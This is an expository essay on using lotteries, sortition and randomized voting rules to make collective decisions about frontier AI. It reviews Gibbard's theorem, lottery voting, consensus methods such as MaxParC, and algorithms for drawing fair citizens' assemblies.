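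Each member of a mini-public represents only themselves, and only the whole body stands in for the public. Shoemaker favours bodies with hundreds of members who serve briefly and decide one question. He expects people to fawn over them no more than over the jurors in an important trial. A fair draw is not enough by itself, however. Shoemaker agrees that choosing an emperor for life by lot would not be democratic.

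Shoemaker uses the example of a housing co-operative with 400 members and a shared garden to explain why unequal power can be compatible with equality. Each week the co-operative draws the names of a few members to do the gardening, and those members stay out of the draw until everyone has had a turn. A few members do all the work in any week, but all 400 are still equal partners in looking after the garden. He thinks citizens can share the work of government in the same way.

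The analogy works less well for power than for chores. A member who misses a turn at weeding gets a free week, while a citizen who misses a turn at lawmaking must obey laws other people made. Shoemaker accepts that political powers are much weightier, but doesn't think this affects what it takes to be equal partners. It does seem to affect how badly people need their turn. Another downside is that members who represent only themselves owe nothing in particular to the people outside. Reed's constituents could at least confront him and vote against him at the next election.

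Umbers rejects what he calls the Equal Chances Claim, that lotteries satisfy political equality at least as well as democracy does because they give citizens equal chances of power. In the abstract of his article, reproduced in *Umbers* (2019) on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, he argues that lottocratic systems necessarily create objectionable social and political inequalities "in a way that democracies do not". He also points out that elections give ordinary people ways to take part and give politicians a reason to find out what citizens want. The blog counters that these benefits are essentially symbolic, much as Jakobi says of the vote.

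"Necessarily" is too strong for some of the systems Umbers has in mind. His objection fits López-Guerra's proposal well, because distributing the right to vote by lot would divide citizens into voters and non-voters, at least for one election. It is weaker against lottery voting, where everyone casts a ballot and, if officials never reveal whose ballot they drew, nobody can look up to the winner or curry favour with them. It applies partly to assemblies chosen by lot. Their members visibly have more power than other people, but so do members of elected parliaments, who usually keep it for years. The objection is strongest on accountability, because voters can remove a parliament but not an assembly.

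Umbers accepts some uses of random selection. His thesis proposes a citizens' assembly to review how governments treat people with cognitive disabilities, and the reforms it recommends would go to a referendum. An assembly like this gives citizens another way to take part in politics while preserving their equal vote.

### When almost nobody gets a turn

Shoemaker's garden depends on everyone getting a turn within a reasonable time. If the co-operative draws ten names a week, it reaches all 400 members in 40 weeks. Politics can come close to this in small places. In a town of 20,000 adults, four 100-person assemblies a year would offer 24,000 seats over 60 years, enough for roughly one turn each. In Germany, even 100 national assemblies a year with 500 members each would reach only about one voter in 20 over the same period. With a yearly world assembly of 1,000 people, each person's lifetime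 odds of serving would be about 1 in 98,000.

Such slow rotation would still stop the members from becoming a ruling class, because they would serve for only one decision. But it couldn't make the world's adults equal partners who take turns. Every name would go back into the pool each year, so in theory nobody would be shut out forever. But if a chance partly substitutes for power, as Broome's account implies, a chance this small substitutes for very little.

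People outside the assembly would instead have to rely on its members being similar to them. Jakobi argues that even people who aren't drawn for a national parliament would probably find their interests better represented in one that mirrors society. This argument is more about results than equal power, and it works better for large groups than for small ones. In a simple draw for 1,000 seats, a country with 5.9 million adults would get one seat on average, but about 37% of the time it would get none.

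However, nobody holds world elections on frontier AI, so most people would have no vote to give up in exchange for their chance of a seat. Umbers's defence of universal suffrage therefore has much less force here than it does within a democracy. Even a minute equal chance would be a small gain in political equality compared with leaving the decisions to a few companies and governments. The exception is voters in countries that can already regulate the AI companies, above all the United States. If a world assembly could overrule Congress, Americans would lose part of the value of their vote and get almost no chance of a seat in return. They would lose much less if the assembly's proposals needed Congress's approval, but then everyone else's chance of a seat would be worth less too.

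## Deciding by one randomly drawn vote

Lottery voting would let all 5.9 billion of the world's adults take part in a decision, which no assembly can do. Once everyone had voted, officials could number the valid ballots and draw one number in public. The ballot with that number would determine the outcome.

### Why an honest vote is always best

Suppose that in a city of 100,000 voters, 45% want AI tutors in every class, 40% want them only for older pupils, and 15% want a ban. Under the usual rule, where the option with the most votes wins, people who want a ban have a reason to lie. The ban will lose anyway, but if they all vote for the middle option, they get their second choice instead of their third.

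Lottery voting removes this temptation. A supporter of the ban will almost certainly not have their ballot drawn, in which case their vote makes no difference. If it is drawn, the option on it becomes the city's policy, so they do best by choosing the option they like most. An honest vote is therefore never worse than a dishonest one, and voters don't need polls to work this out.

Very few other rules have this property. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers every rule that turns voters' rankings into a probability of winning for each option. Rules without chance count too, since they just give one option a probability of 100%. Suppose that a rule meets four conditions:

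- There are at least three options, and each voter ranks all of them without ties.
- The rule uses only these rankings, so voters can't report how strongly they feel.
- No voter can ever do better on average by submitting a false ranking, whatever their feelings about the options and however others vote.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the lower one has no chance of winning.

The only rules that satisfy all four give each voter *i* a fixed chance α*ᵢ* of deciding, and then pick that voter's favourite. The probability that option *x* wins is

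$$p(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,x \text{ is } i\text{'s favourite}} \alpha_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

A voter whose chance is 1 is a dictator. If the rule treats all *N* voters alike, each has a chance of 1/*N*, which is lottery voting. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein. It follows from a more general theorem that drops the fourth condition and so allows a few more rules. For example, organisers could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would gain by lying, but every voter might prefer a third option to both of those drawn.

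Gibbard took the theorem as bad news because he regarded all of these rules as grossly defective. *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use chance, is more positive (Brandt 2017). Without chance, a rule that never rewards dishonest voting and can produce three or more outcomes has to make one person dictator. Giving everyone an equal chance to decide is clearly fairer, although being fairer than a dictatorship is a low standard.

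The argument that lottery voting encourages honesty is also weaker than it first seems. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pause AI development, majority rule also gives voters no reason to lie. With more options, some voters will have several equal favourites. Brandt describes the standard fix, in which officials put all the voters in a random order. The first voter narrows the list to their favourites, the next narrows what remains, and so on. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of handling ties preserves both honesty and efficiency. A result is efficient here if no other lottery over the options would be better for some voters and worse for none.

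### Electing a parliament or deciding a question

The name "lottery voting" comes from the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar, who proposed it as a way to elect legislatures. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), each district votes much as American districts do today, and officials draw one ballot to decide the winner. Any single result might be odd, but luck mostly evens out across a whole legislature. A party with 5% support in each of 100 districts would win five seats on average. It would have about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight, and only a 0.6% chance of winning none. Under the current rules, it would probably never win a seat.

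Amar also points out that politicians could no longer gain seats by redrawing district boundaries. As long as the districts have equal numbers of voters, a party's expected number of seats depends only on its total vote. Representatives would have more reason to please people outside their base, since raising their support from 51% to 90% would greatly improve their chances of re-election.

Amar rejected the method for governors, because an eccentric governor could paralyse a state, whereas one eccentric among fifty legislators can't do much harm. He also rejected it for votes on individual bills, because the losers could propose the same bill again the next day and hope for better luck. Forbidding this would be foolish, because circumstances change and a legislature sometimes needs to reconsider. In his design, the legislature would therefore decide by majority vote.

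But even a faction with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision, as Heitzig and Simmons (2020) note in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. Saunders proposes making the decisions themselves by one randomly drawn vote. This gives minorities a chance of getting their way, but luck can even out only over many decisions, and only if they matter about equally.

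### What a persistent minority gains

Saunders imagines a society in which three-quarters of people are economizers, who always want the cheapest policy, and the rest are aesthetes, who would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. If the society faces four decisions about things like pollution and planting trees, majority rule gives the economizers all four, which seems unfair. Tossing a coin each time would give the aesthetes two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting would give them one on average, although they would still have a 32% chance of losing all four.

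Persistent exclusion also happens to countries. Saunders mentions the European Economic Community, whose weighted voting system in 1958 gave Luxembourg a vote that could never change a result. An international body on AI could easily do the same to small countries.

In another of Saunders's examples, eight people make eight decisions. Five of them always vote one way and three the other. Saunders counts one unit of self-determination whenever a person gets their way. Under majority rule, the five win every time, for a total of 40 units, and the three get nothing. If the groups instead win in proportion to their size, each of the five gets five units and each of the three gets three. The total falls to 34, but everyone has a share. Lottery voting would produce this split on average.

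Strength of feeling alone can justify giving a minority its way, but never a lottery. The loss of six units assumes that every win is equally valuable, but the minority may care more. If each of the three cares more than 5/3 times as much about a decision as each of the five, lottery voting produces more total satisfaction than majority rule, but letting the three win every time would produce even more.

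A better reason to prefer the proportional split is that the first few wins probably matter most. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the number of wins, total satisfaction is 14.1 when the majority wins every decision and 16.4 under the proportional split. People who never get their way may well value their first win that highly. Someone who rejects this assumption can still prefer the split because it is fairer.

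Saunders defends lottery voting only under fairly narrow conditions. The minority must be persistent, because if majorities keep changing, everyone wins fairly often anyway. No option should be objectively terrible, and the dispute should be about conflicting interests, not facts. He also thinks lottery voting is more suitable where people trust each other and the stakes are small, as when friends choose a restaurant. He mainly wants to show that majority rule needs a better defence than it usually gets, which requires only that lottery voting is sometimes reasonable.

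### The objections Saunders answers

The most worrying objection is that extremists will sometimes win. Saunders replies that racist policies are wrong because they are unjust, and would be just as wrong with 60% support. Courts can strike them down under either system. A minimum level of support, perhaps 10%, could also keep out fringe options. And some people may vote for extremists only because they expect them to lose. Saunders cites a Palestinian who said he had voted for Hamas just to shock its rival Fatah, and wouldn't have done so if he had thought Hamas might win.

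Protest voters might become more careful, but committed extremists would have less reason to moderate, because they could win by luck without the compromises that majority rule requires. Saunders suggests public ballots, so that people would have to defend unreasonable demands openly. This would also expose voters to bribery and intimidation, which seems a serious drawback.

Another objection is that a fair draw can still produce unfair results. A group with a quarter of the votes has a 5.6% chance of losing ten draws in a row. Saunders accepts this, since the procedure guarantees proportional chances and not proportional results. Taking turns would be more reliable, but he thinks it impractical when the groups change, and each group would scheme to have its turn when an important decision came up.

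Critics also object that a draw makes persuasion pointless. If a debate moves opinion from evenly divided to 75–25, the side that won the argument still has a 25% chance of losing the draw. In Saunders's counterexample, opinion moves from 90–10 to 60–40. The minority was clearly more persuasive but still loses under majority rule, while under lottery voting its chance of winning rises from 10% to 40%. This is a good answer to the objection, but a less convincing defence of giving the losing side a 25% chance in the first case, especially if that side was wrong about the facts.

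The last objection is that different groups will win different draws, leaving an incoherent set of policies. Majority rule has a similar problem, because separate majorities can vote to cut taxes, raise education spending and raise defence spending when the budget allows only two of the three. Saunders would put closely connected decisions on one ballot and announce each result before the next vote. To stop losers from immediately reopening a question, he would protect each decision for a period that voters choose when they vote on it. Voters wouldn't yet know who had won, so they would have to weigh protecting a good result against being stuck with a bad one. This partly answers Amar, but a fixed period is still a problem in a field like AI, where a reasonable rule can become dangerous within months.

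### When nobody can undo the result

A group with a share *s* of the votes has a chance of 1 − (1 − *s*)*ⁿ* of winning at least one of *n* draws, which rises quickly as *n* increases.

| Group's share of votes | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% |

Lottery voting is supposed to let a small minority win occasionally, and if the decision is reversible, a later vote can undo it. If 1% of the city's voters want AI tutors to replace all its teachers, and one of their votes is drawn, the city has a very bad school year and then votes again. But suppose the 1% want a company to publish the weights of a model that can help people design dangerous pathogens. Weights are the numbers that define a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Once people have copied them, no later vote can get them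 back.

Repeating the vote doesn't help here, because an irreversible option needs to win only once. If 90% of voters oppose publication and the world votes once a year, there is still a 65% chance of publication within ten years. Majority rule is much safer in this case, at least while the 90% don't change their minds.

Saunders's own conditions rule out this use, since publishing the weights could be a terrible option. But people disagree about which options are terrible. Some think a pause in AI development would be the real disaster, because it would delay medical treatments. That dispute is largely about facts, and Saunders also excludes factual questions. If voters are more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, so drawing one ballot discards useful information. Most decisions about how fast to develop frontier AI therefore look unsuitable for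 lottery voting.

Drawing one vote at random suits some smaller decisions much better than large ones. Suppose a government can afford to add one new language to its public AI services each year, and the largest language community always outvotes the others. Here a persistent minority loses because its interests differ from the majority's, and a bad draw would not be catastrophic for anyone.

Organisers could make lottery voting safer by taking some options off the ballot. Within a country, a constitutional court could remove options that violate people's rights. No court has such authority over AI decisions worldwide, and whoever drew up the list of forbidden options would have far more power than the person whose ballot was drawn. A simpler rule would be to use the draw only for reversible options and require a large majority for irreversible ones. People would still argue about which options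 are reversible, but probably less than about which are too dangerous.

A minimum level of support would stop the 1% group but not the 10% group. It would also give some voters a reason not to vote for their first choice. If an option has 9% support and needs 10%, each of its supporters would do better to vote for a second choice that is sure to enter the draw. Amar's threshold of 1% would cause less of this. He proposed it because he worried that people would vote for themselves in the hope of winning a seat.

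### The lost compromise

Even with no extremists, lottery voting can produce a result that everyone regrets. Suppose three equally large groups have to choose one set of principles for a publicly funded AI model. Each group values the set it wrote at 1 and the other groups' sets at 0. There is also a compromise, which everyone values at 0.9.

Each voter does best by voting for their favourite, so nobody votes for the compromise. Each group's favourite wins a third of the time, which gives each group an expected value of 0.33, although the compromise would have given every group 0.9 for certain. Gibbard uses a case with the same structure to prove that only a plain dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides, can make honest voting always best and never pass up such a compromise.

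No voter can solve this alone. If one of 300 voters switches to the compromise, 1/300 of the probability moves from an option they value at 1 to one they value at 0.9. The voter loses slightly, while the 200 people in the other two groups benefit much more. This is the same problem as paying for a public good when nobody else has to contribute.

Majority rule would do better in this example, because the compromise would beat each of the other options by two groups to one. It does worse when one group has a majority by itself. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes a group of ten people in which six favour option A, four favour option B, and all like option C almost as much as their favourite. The six can outvote the others and choose A, so they have no reason to consider C.

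### Using the draw as a fallback

Heitzig and Simmons propose giving each voter two ballots, one to name a possible consensus option and one to name their favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, officials draw one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option named on it wins.

If the six people who want A block C, they now have a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, instead of getting A for certain. If they value A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.9, they should accept C, as should the other four. The three groups from the earlier example should accept their compromise for the same reason. Heitzig and Simmons prove that if there is a compromise that everyone prefers to the lottery, the only outcomes that no coalition would want to upset involve a consensus that nobody considers worse than the lottery.

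The method's weakness is that every voter must agree to avoid a random draw. One stubborn person among the 300 voters could force a draw, and a vote of billions would certainly include a few such people. They might also use this power as leverage. If one group would publish dangerous model weights whenever it won the draw, everyone else would have a strong reason to make concessions to win its agreement.

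Under a more lenient rule, people approve as many options as they like, one ballot is drawn at random, and the most widely approved option on it wins. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, explain that this fails because, when everyone approves a compromise, one group can gain by withdrawing its approval. Its own ballots then count for its favourite, while everyone else's still count for the compromise.

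Their solution, MaxParC (short for Maximal Partial Consensus), makes approval conditional. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 means the voter approves the option if less than 10% of voters don't approve it. Officials work out who approves what, draw a ballot at random, and choose the most widely approved option among the options approved on that ballot.

In the example with 300 voters, suppose everyone rates their favourite at 100 and the compromise at 10. All of them then approve the compromise, so it wins for certain. If one person refuses to approve it, everyone else still approves, because less than 10% are holding out. The compromise then has a 299 in 300 chance of winning, and the person who refused controls only the remaining 1 in 300. If a group of 100 refuses, a third of the voters are holding out, so everyone else's approval lapses too. The decision goes back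 to the plain lottery, and the group that refused gets 0.33 instead of 0.9.

Voters still have to choose how much refusal to tolerate. With a rating of 10, up to 29 of the 300 voters can hold out without breaking the agreement, and each holdout gains slightly. Lower ratings would allow fewer holdouts but make the agreement more fragile.

Another method, the Nash Lottery, uses the voters' ratings to choose the probabilities directly. If *rᵢₓ* is voter *i*'s rating of option *x*, it picks the winning probabilities *pₓ* that maximise

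$$\sum_i \log\left(\sum_x r_{ix}\, p_x\right)$$

The inner sum is the voter's expected rating of the result. Because the logarithm falls without limit as this approaches zero, the method always gives every voter some chance of an option they like. If each group likes only its own favourite, the probabilities match the sizes of the groups. A good enough compromise gets all the probability. But officials need a computer to find the solution, and a voter who raises their rating of one option can sometimes help a different one, which would be hard to explain to voters.

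Heitzig and Simmons (2020) compared MaxParC and the Nash Lottery with common voting rules in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 67% under most of the majority-based rules, 61% under both new methods and 57% under plain lottery voting. The new methods therefore closed a little less than half of the gap between lottery voting and most majority-based rules. They were also less random than lottery voting. The most likely option had an average chance of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash Lottery.

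The authors consider the remaining loss small compared with the inequality that majority rule produces. In over three-quarters of the simulated decisions, the gap in satisfaction between the average voter and the worst-off voter under one majority-based rule was at least seven times the average satisfaction lost by using MaxParC. But this comparison doesn't measure how much of the gap MaxParC would close. The simulated voters also bargain and follow strategies that the researchers wrote, and it isn't obvious that real people would understand conditional approval.

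Heitzig and colleagues tested MaxParC on people recruited online to divide money. A sizeable fraction preferred it to ordinary voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. This is a serious obstacle, because a majority would usually have to agree before any group adopted the method. Heitzig and colleagues recommend it only for frequent decisions that aren't momentous, which includes the yearly choice of a language but not a decision to pause AI development.

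### Random choice within AI systems

Philosophers have also considered random choice as a way for a single agent to decide between moral theories. Suppose that a person, or an AI system, thinks one theory is 60% likely to be right and a rival 40% likely. If the agent always followed the likelier theory, the other would have no influence, like a minority that is always outvoted. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that the agent imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in 2021 and called this rule proportional chances voting.

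The imagined lottery gives the larger group of delegates a reason to bargain, much as the fallback does in Heitzig and Simmons's methods. For example, a delegate whose theory gives great weight to animals and little to art can trade votes on art for votes on animals. In Bostrom's version, the agent then takes the action with the most votes, without an actual draw. Imaginary delegates can keep believing in the lottery, but real voters would soon notice that it never happens, and the majority would stop compromising.

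A similar choice arises when developers train a model on the preferences of many people. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a voting rule that receives a request and, at least in principle, the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, then selects one response. They point out that most current systems ignore these preferences or have no way to receive them. One fairness standard they discuss is that a group with *x*% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least *x*% of the decisions.

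Random dictatorship would meet this standard on average. For each disputed request, the developer would draw one stakeholder and train the model to give the answer that person ranks first. By Gibbard's theorem, if there are at least three possible answers, any other rule based on rankings would either reward false rankings in some cases or sometimes pick an answer that everyone considers worse than another. False rankings are probably a minor concern with paid raters who don't know how the developer combines their answers. They would be a much greater concern if governments, companies and campaign groups supplied the rankings, because these groups would have the motive and the expertise to submit false ones.

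The lost compromise is a bigger problem for AI systems, because an answer can often include several views. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, a chatbot helps school pupils find university courses, and eight of its ten stakeholders are educational institutions that want attention for their own programmes. If the developer drew one stakeholder for each question, a pupil who asked about careers in video games might hear about only one university. Listing several suitable courses would be better for the pupil and probably acceptable to most of the universities. A draw makes more sense when the model has to choose between incompatible actions, such as refusing a request or carrying it out.

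Developers would also have to choose between one draw for everything and a fresh draw for each question. Suppose that a quarter of the stakeholders share an outlook and the model faces 100 equally important disputed questions. With a single draw, they have a 25% chance of deciding all 100 and otherwise decide none. With fresh draws, they decide 25 on average and have about a 95% chance of deciding between 17 and 33. Heitzig and Simmons make the same point about marriage, arguing that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that tossing one for each everyday decision would be less bad.

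Brandt notes that such rules can produce shares of time or money instead of lotteries. A model that answers millions of questions comes close to this, since each outlook would shape a predictable share of its answers. The disadvantage is inconsistency. Two people who asked the same question about euthanasia might get opposite advice without knowing that it depended on a draw.

Fresh draws are also worse at preventing things that must never happen. Suppose that 1% of stakeholders want the model to help anyone who asks about making a pathogen. A single draw has a 99% chance of giving them no influence. With a fresh draw for each of a million such requests, the model would help about 10,000 times. A developer who used fresh draws for contested values would still need a fixed rule for requests like these.

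## How assembly members are drawn and how equal their chances are

In lottery voting, every ballot is already in the box when officials make the draw, so equal chances are easy to guarantee. This is harder for a citizens' assembly, because members have to give up several days and most people say no. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5% of people are willing to take part. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people at random and draw the members from those who volunteer.

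### Invitations and volunteers

For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies, invited 30,000 randomly chosen households. About 60,000 eligible people lived in them, and 1,715 of those people volunteered for the 110 seats. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that highly educated people, older people, city dwellers, men and non-white people were more likely than others to volunteer. Only four volunteers said that climate change didn't concern them at all, too few to fill the six or seven seats that matched that group's share of the population.

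Sending invitations can be difficult in Germany because each municipality keeps its own residents' contact details, and organisers can work with only a limited number of municipalities. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues develop ways to keep every resident's chance equal under this limit. A simple approach is to draw municipalities with probability proportional to their population and send the same number of letters to each one drawn. A city of a million is then 100 times as likely to be drawn as a town of 10,000, but each of its residents is only one-hundredth as likely to get a letter if the city is drawn, so the overall chances are equal.

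### How quotas make chances unequal

Suppose a town invites 2,000 residents to volunteer for a ten-seat assembly. Graduates make up 30% of the town but 60% of the volunteers. A simple draw from the volunteers would give graduates six seats on average, twice their share. Organisers usually prevent this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members from each group. Here the quotas reserve three seats for graduates and seven for everyone else.

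| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 600 | 1,400 |
| Volunteers | 60 | 40 |
| Seats | 3 | 7 |
| Chance of a seat for each volunteer | 5% | 17.5% |
| Average chance for each person invited | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A graduate who volunteers has less than a third of a non-graduate volunteer's chance of being selected. But graduates are more likely to volunteer, so among people who get a letter, the average graduate has exactly the same chance as the average non-graduate. The last row of the table matters if the main aim is for the assembly to resemble the town, but someone who thinks that willing people deserve equal treatment has a reasonable complaint about the row above it.

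Quotas even out chances only between the groups they cover. A quota for women and a quota for young people don't guarantee the right number of young women. Flanigan and colleagues therefore tried to correct for self-selection person by person. Their method estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation and weights the final draw by the inverse of that probability, so a volunteer with a 1% chance of accepting gets five times the weight of one with a 5% chance. Organisers have no data on the people who refuse, so the researchers compared the British volunteers with respondents to a general population survey.

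In a test on a simulated population of 60 million, the Sortition Foundation's existing software gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance. The new method kept everyone's chance close to equal, though it allowed some groups to miss their proportional number of seats by up to five. It also has to estimate people's willingness to take part from traits such as age, education and region. It treats two people who match on all of these traits as equally willing, even if one is passionate about the subject and the other finds it boring.

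### Raising the lowest chance

Real assemblies have quotas on several traits at once, and each member counts towards a quota for every trait. Suppose the organisers want to fill two seats with one man and one woman, one under 45 and the other older. Nine people volunteer: two younger women, two older men, four older women and one younger man. A valid pair is either a younger woman with an older man, or an older woman with the younger man. The quotas allow both kinds of pair, so the selection method determines how often each kind is picked.

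The Sortition Foundation's old software, which researchers call LEGACY, added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. With the nine volunteers, LEXIMIN picks a younger woman and an older man a third of the time. Everyone then has a 17% chance except the younger man, who has 67%.

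A real pool of volunteers has too many valid panels for a computer to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats until no further panel would help. The organisers then draw one panel from the finished lottery. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live with lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

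The researchers compared the two methods on ten real pools. In nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance. The largest pool had 1,727 people for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The lowest chance in that pool was at most 0.03% under LEGACY, compared with 2.6% under LEXIMIN. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100%, was 5 to 16 percentage points lower under LEXIMIN in nine of the ten pools.

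Once they had volunteered, LEGACY's unluckiest volunteers typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance of being selected. A greater willingness to accept invitations could not have made their overall chances fair, because they would have had to accept 100 times as often as the average person. That is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2 to 5%.

### Lying about traits

Quotas give people a reason to lie. If a graduate in the invented town claims to have no degree, their chance rises from 5% to 17%. Organisers could ask for proof of age, but they can't check an opinion. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a climate panel with two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, only four of whom volunteer. A more concerned volunteer who pretends to be less concerned raises their chance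 from 8% to 40%, and may also take a seat from someone who really is less concerned.

LEXIMIN can make this much worse. The researchers prove that in some pools, however large, a person can raise their chance from zero to 100% by falsely claiming a rare combination of traits that the method needs to help people with low chances. In tests on real pools, LEXIMIN remained vulnerable even to people who simply claimed the scarcest traits. Minimising the highest chance instead protects well against lying, especially in large pools, but it left at least one volunteer with no chance in each of the eight pools the researchers studied.

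Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. It chooses the lottery that minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

In most of the real pools tested, the lowest chance of selection was nearly as high as under LEXIMIN, and the highest was nearly as low as any method could make it.

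A newer approach makes every valid panel equally likely instead of controlling each person's chances. With the nine volunteers, this means drawing two names at random and starting again whenever the pair breaks a quota. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found a way to do this without redrawing until a valid panel comes up. The table gives each volunteer's chance under the four methods, compared with an average of 22%.

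| Method | Younger women (2) | Older men (2) | Older women (4) | Younger man (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 17% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Goldilocks | 28% | 28% | 11% | 44% |
| Lowest possible maximum | 33% | 33% | 8% | 33% |

The maximally random method worked on 78 of 86 real pools, failing on some with unusually many quotas. Across the 47 pools where the researchers could compare fairness, the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool averaged 3.4%, against 2.1% for LEGACY and 8.0% for LEXIMIN. The random method's panels contained a wider range of trait combinations than LEXIMIN's, which come from a short list of possible panels. When the researchers removed one quota, such as age, LEXIMIN often had no chance of meeting it by luck, while the random method had some chance. The researchers also prove that, under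 certain assumptions, the random method is about as resistant to lying by pool members as any method can be when pools are large.

They also developed a slower version that takes its target chances from LEXIMIN or Goldilocks and otherwise makes the choice of panel as random as possible. If an assembly could restrict a company's products, the company's supporters and opponents would both have a strong motive to lie, so Goldilocks chances would probably be the better target. But the choice of method has a limited effect, because in at least half of the 47 pools, some volunteer was practically certain of a seat under every method, for example because every valid panel had to include them.

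### Replacing people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. In *Alternates, Assemble!*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) studied dropouts from 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with insecure housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. These groups overlap with the ones quotas are supposed to protect.

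Organisers usually choose alternates in advance, sometimes by selecting a whole second panel. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas. In simulations where the estimated risks were correct, having half as many alternates as members worked as well as being able to call on everyone left in the pool. With the real dropouts from three American assemblies, no method was clearly best, although the methods closest to current practice usually did worst.

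However, the new method chooses alternates without a lottery, so someone with the right traits is sure to be on the reserve list while other volunteers have no chance. Assos and colleagues suggest finding many equally good sets of alternates and drawing one at random, but sometimes only one set is best. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, try to avoid the problem by choosing the original panel so that it stays balanced after people leave.

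### When a random panel gets the majority wrong

Even if everyone agreed to serve, luck could give the minority a majority of the seats. Suppose the public splits 52 to 48 in favour of a proposal and organisers draw 100 people at random. The panel will have 52 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Opponents will have a majority on 31% of panels, and another 7% will be tied.

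| Public opinion | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 34% | 31% | 10% |
| 55–45 | 21% | 13% | 0.07% |
| 60–40 | 7% | 2% | practically zero |

*Chance that the minority has a majority on a purely random panel, not counting ties.*

A panel would need about 1,700 members to have a 95% chance of matching a 52–48 majority. This is a weak objection to assemblies that require 75% support for a recommendation, because a proposal with 52% support would almost never reach that level by luck. The objection matters more for a small panel that decides by simple majority.

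Quotas reduce the error, but usually not by much. Suppose 70% of one half of the population supports the proposal and 34% of the other half does. Giving each half exactly 50 seats would lower the chance of the wrong majority from 31% to 30%. A quota on opinion about the proposal itself would remove nearly all the error, at least before the discussion starts, but people could lie about their views to get a seat.

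Self-selection is a bigger problem because a larger panel doesn't fix it. Suppose 48% of the public supports a proposal, but supporters are 20% more likely to volunteer than opponents of the same age, sex and education. On average, supporters would get 52.6% of the seats. They would have a majority about two-thirds of the time on a panel of 100, and 94% of the time on a panel of 1,000.

Members may change their minds as they learn about a subject during deliberation, so their final vote isn't supposed to match what the public thought beforehand. It is better compared with what the whole public would think after the same discussion, which nobody can observe. Persuasive members can also sway the rest, so two panels drawn from the same public could differ by more than the table implies.

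### Drawing members from the whole world

No register lists everyone on Earth, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis drew locations first. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they used a NASA database of population density to draw 100 points on the globe, then found a community organisation as close as possible to each.

This would give everyone an equal chance if the choice among residents near each point were also random, because an area with twice as many people is twice as likely to get a point, but each resident then competes with twice as many neighbours. However, local recruitment wasn't random. Under the *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, each local organisation had to find four to six willing people, half men and half women, in the street or by knocking on doors. One of them would then get the seat by random selection.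 People who were out at work or lived far from the host were less likely to meet a recruiter. For a point near Cologne, Democracy International reports that recruiters also used phone trees, which favour people with lots of contacts, and that an algorithm made the final selection, taking into account age, gender, education, literacy and opinion on climate change.

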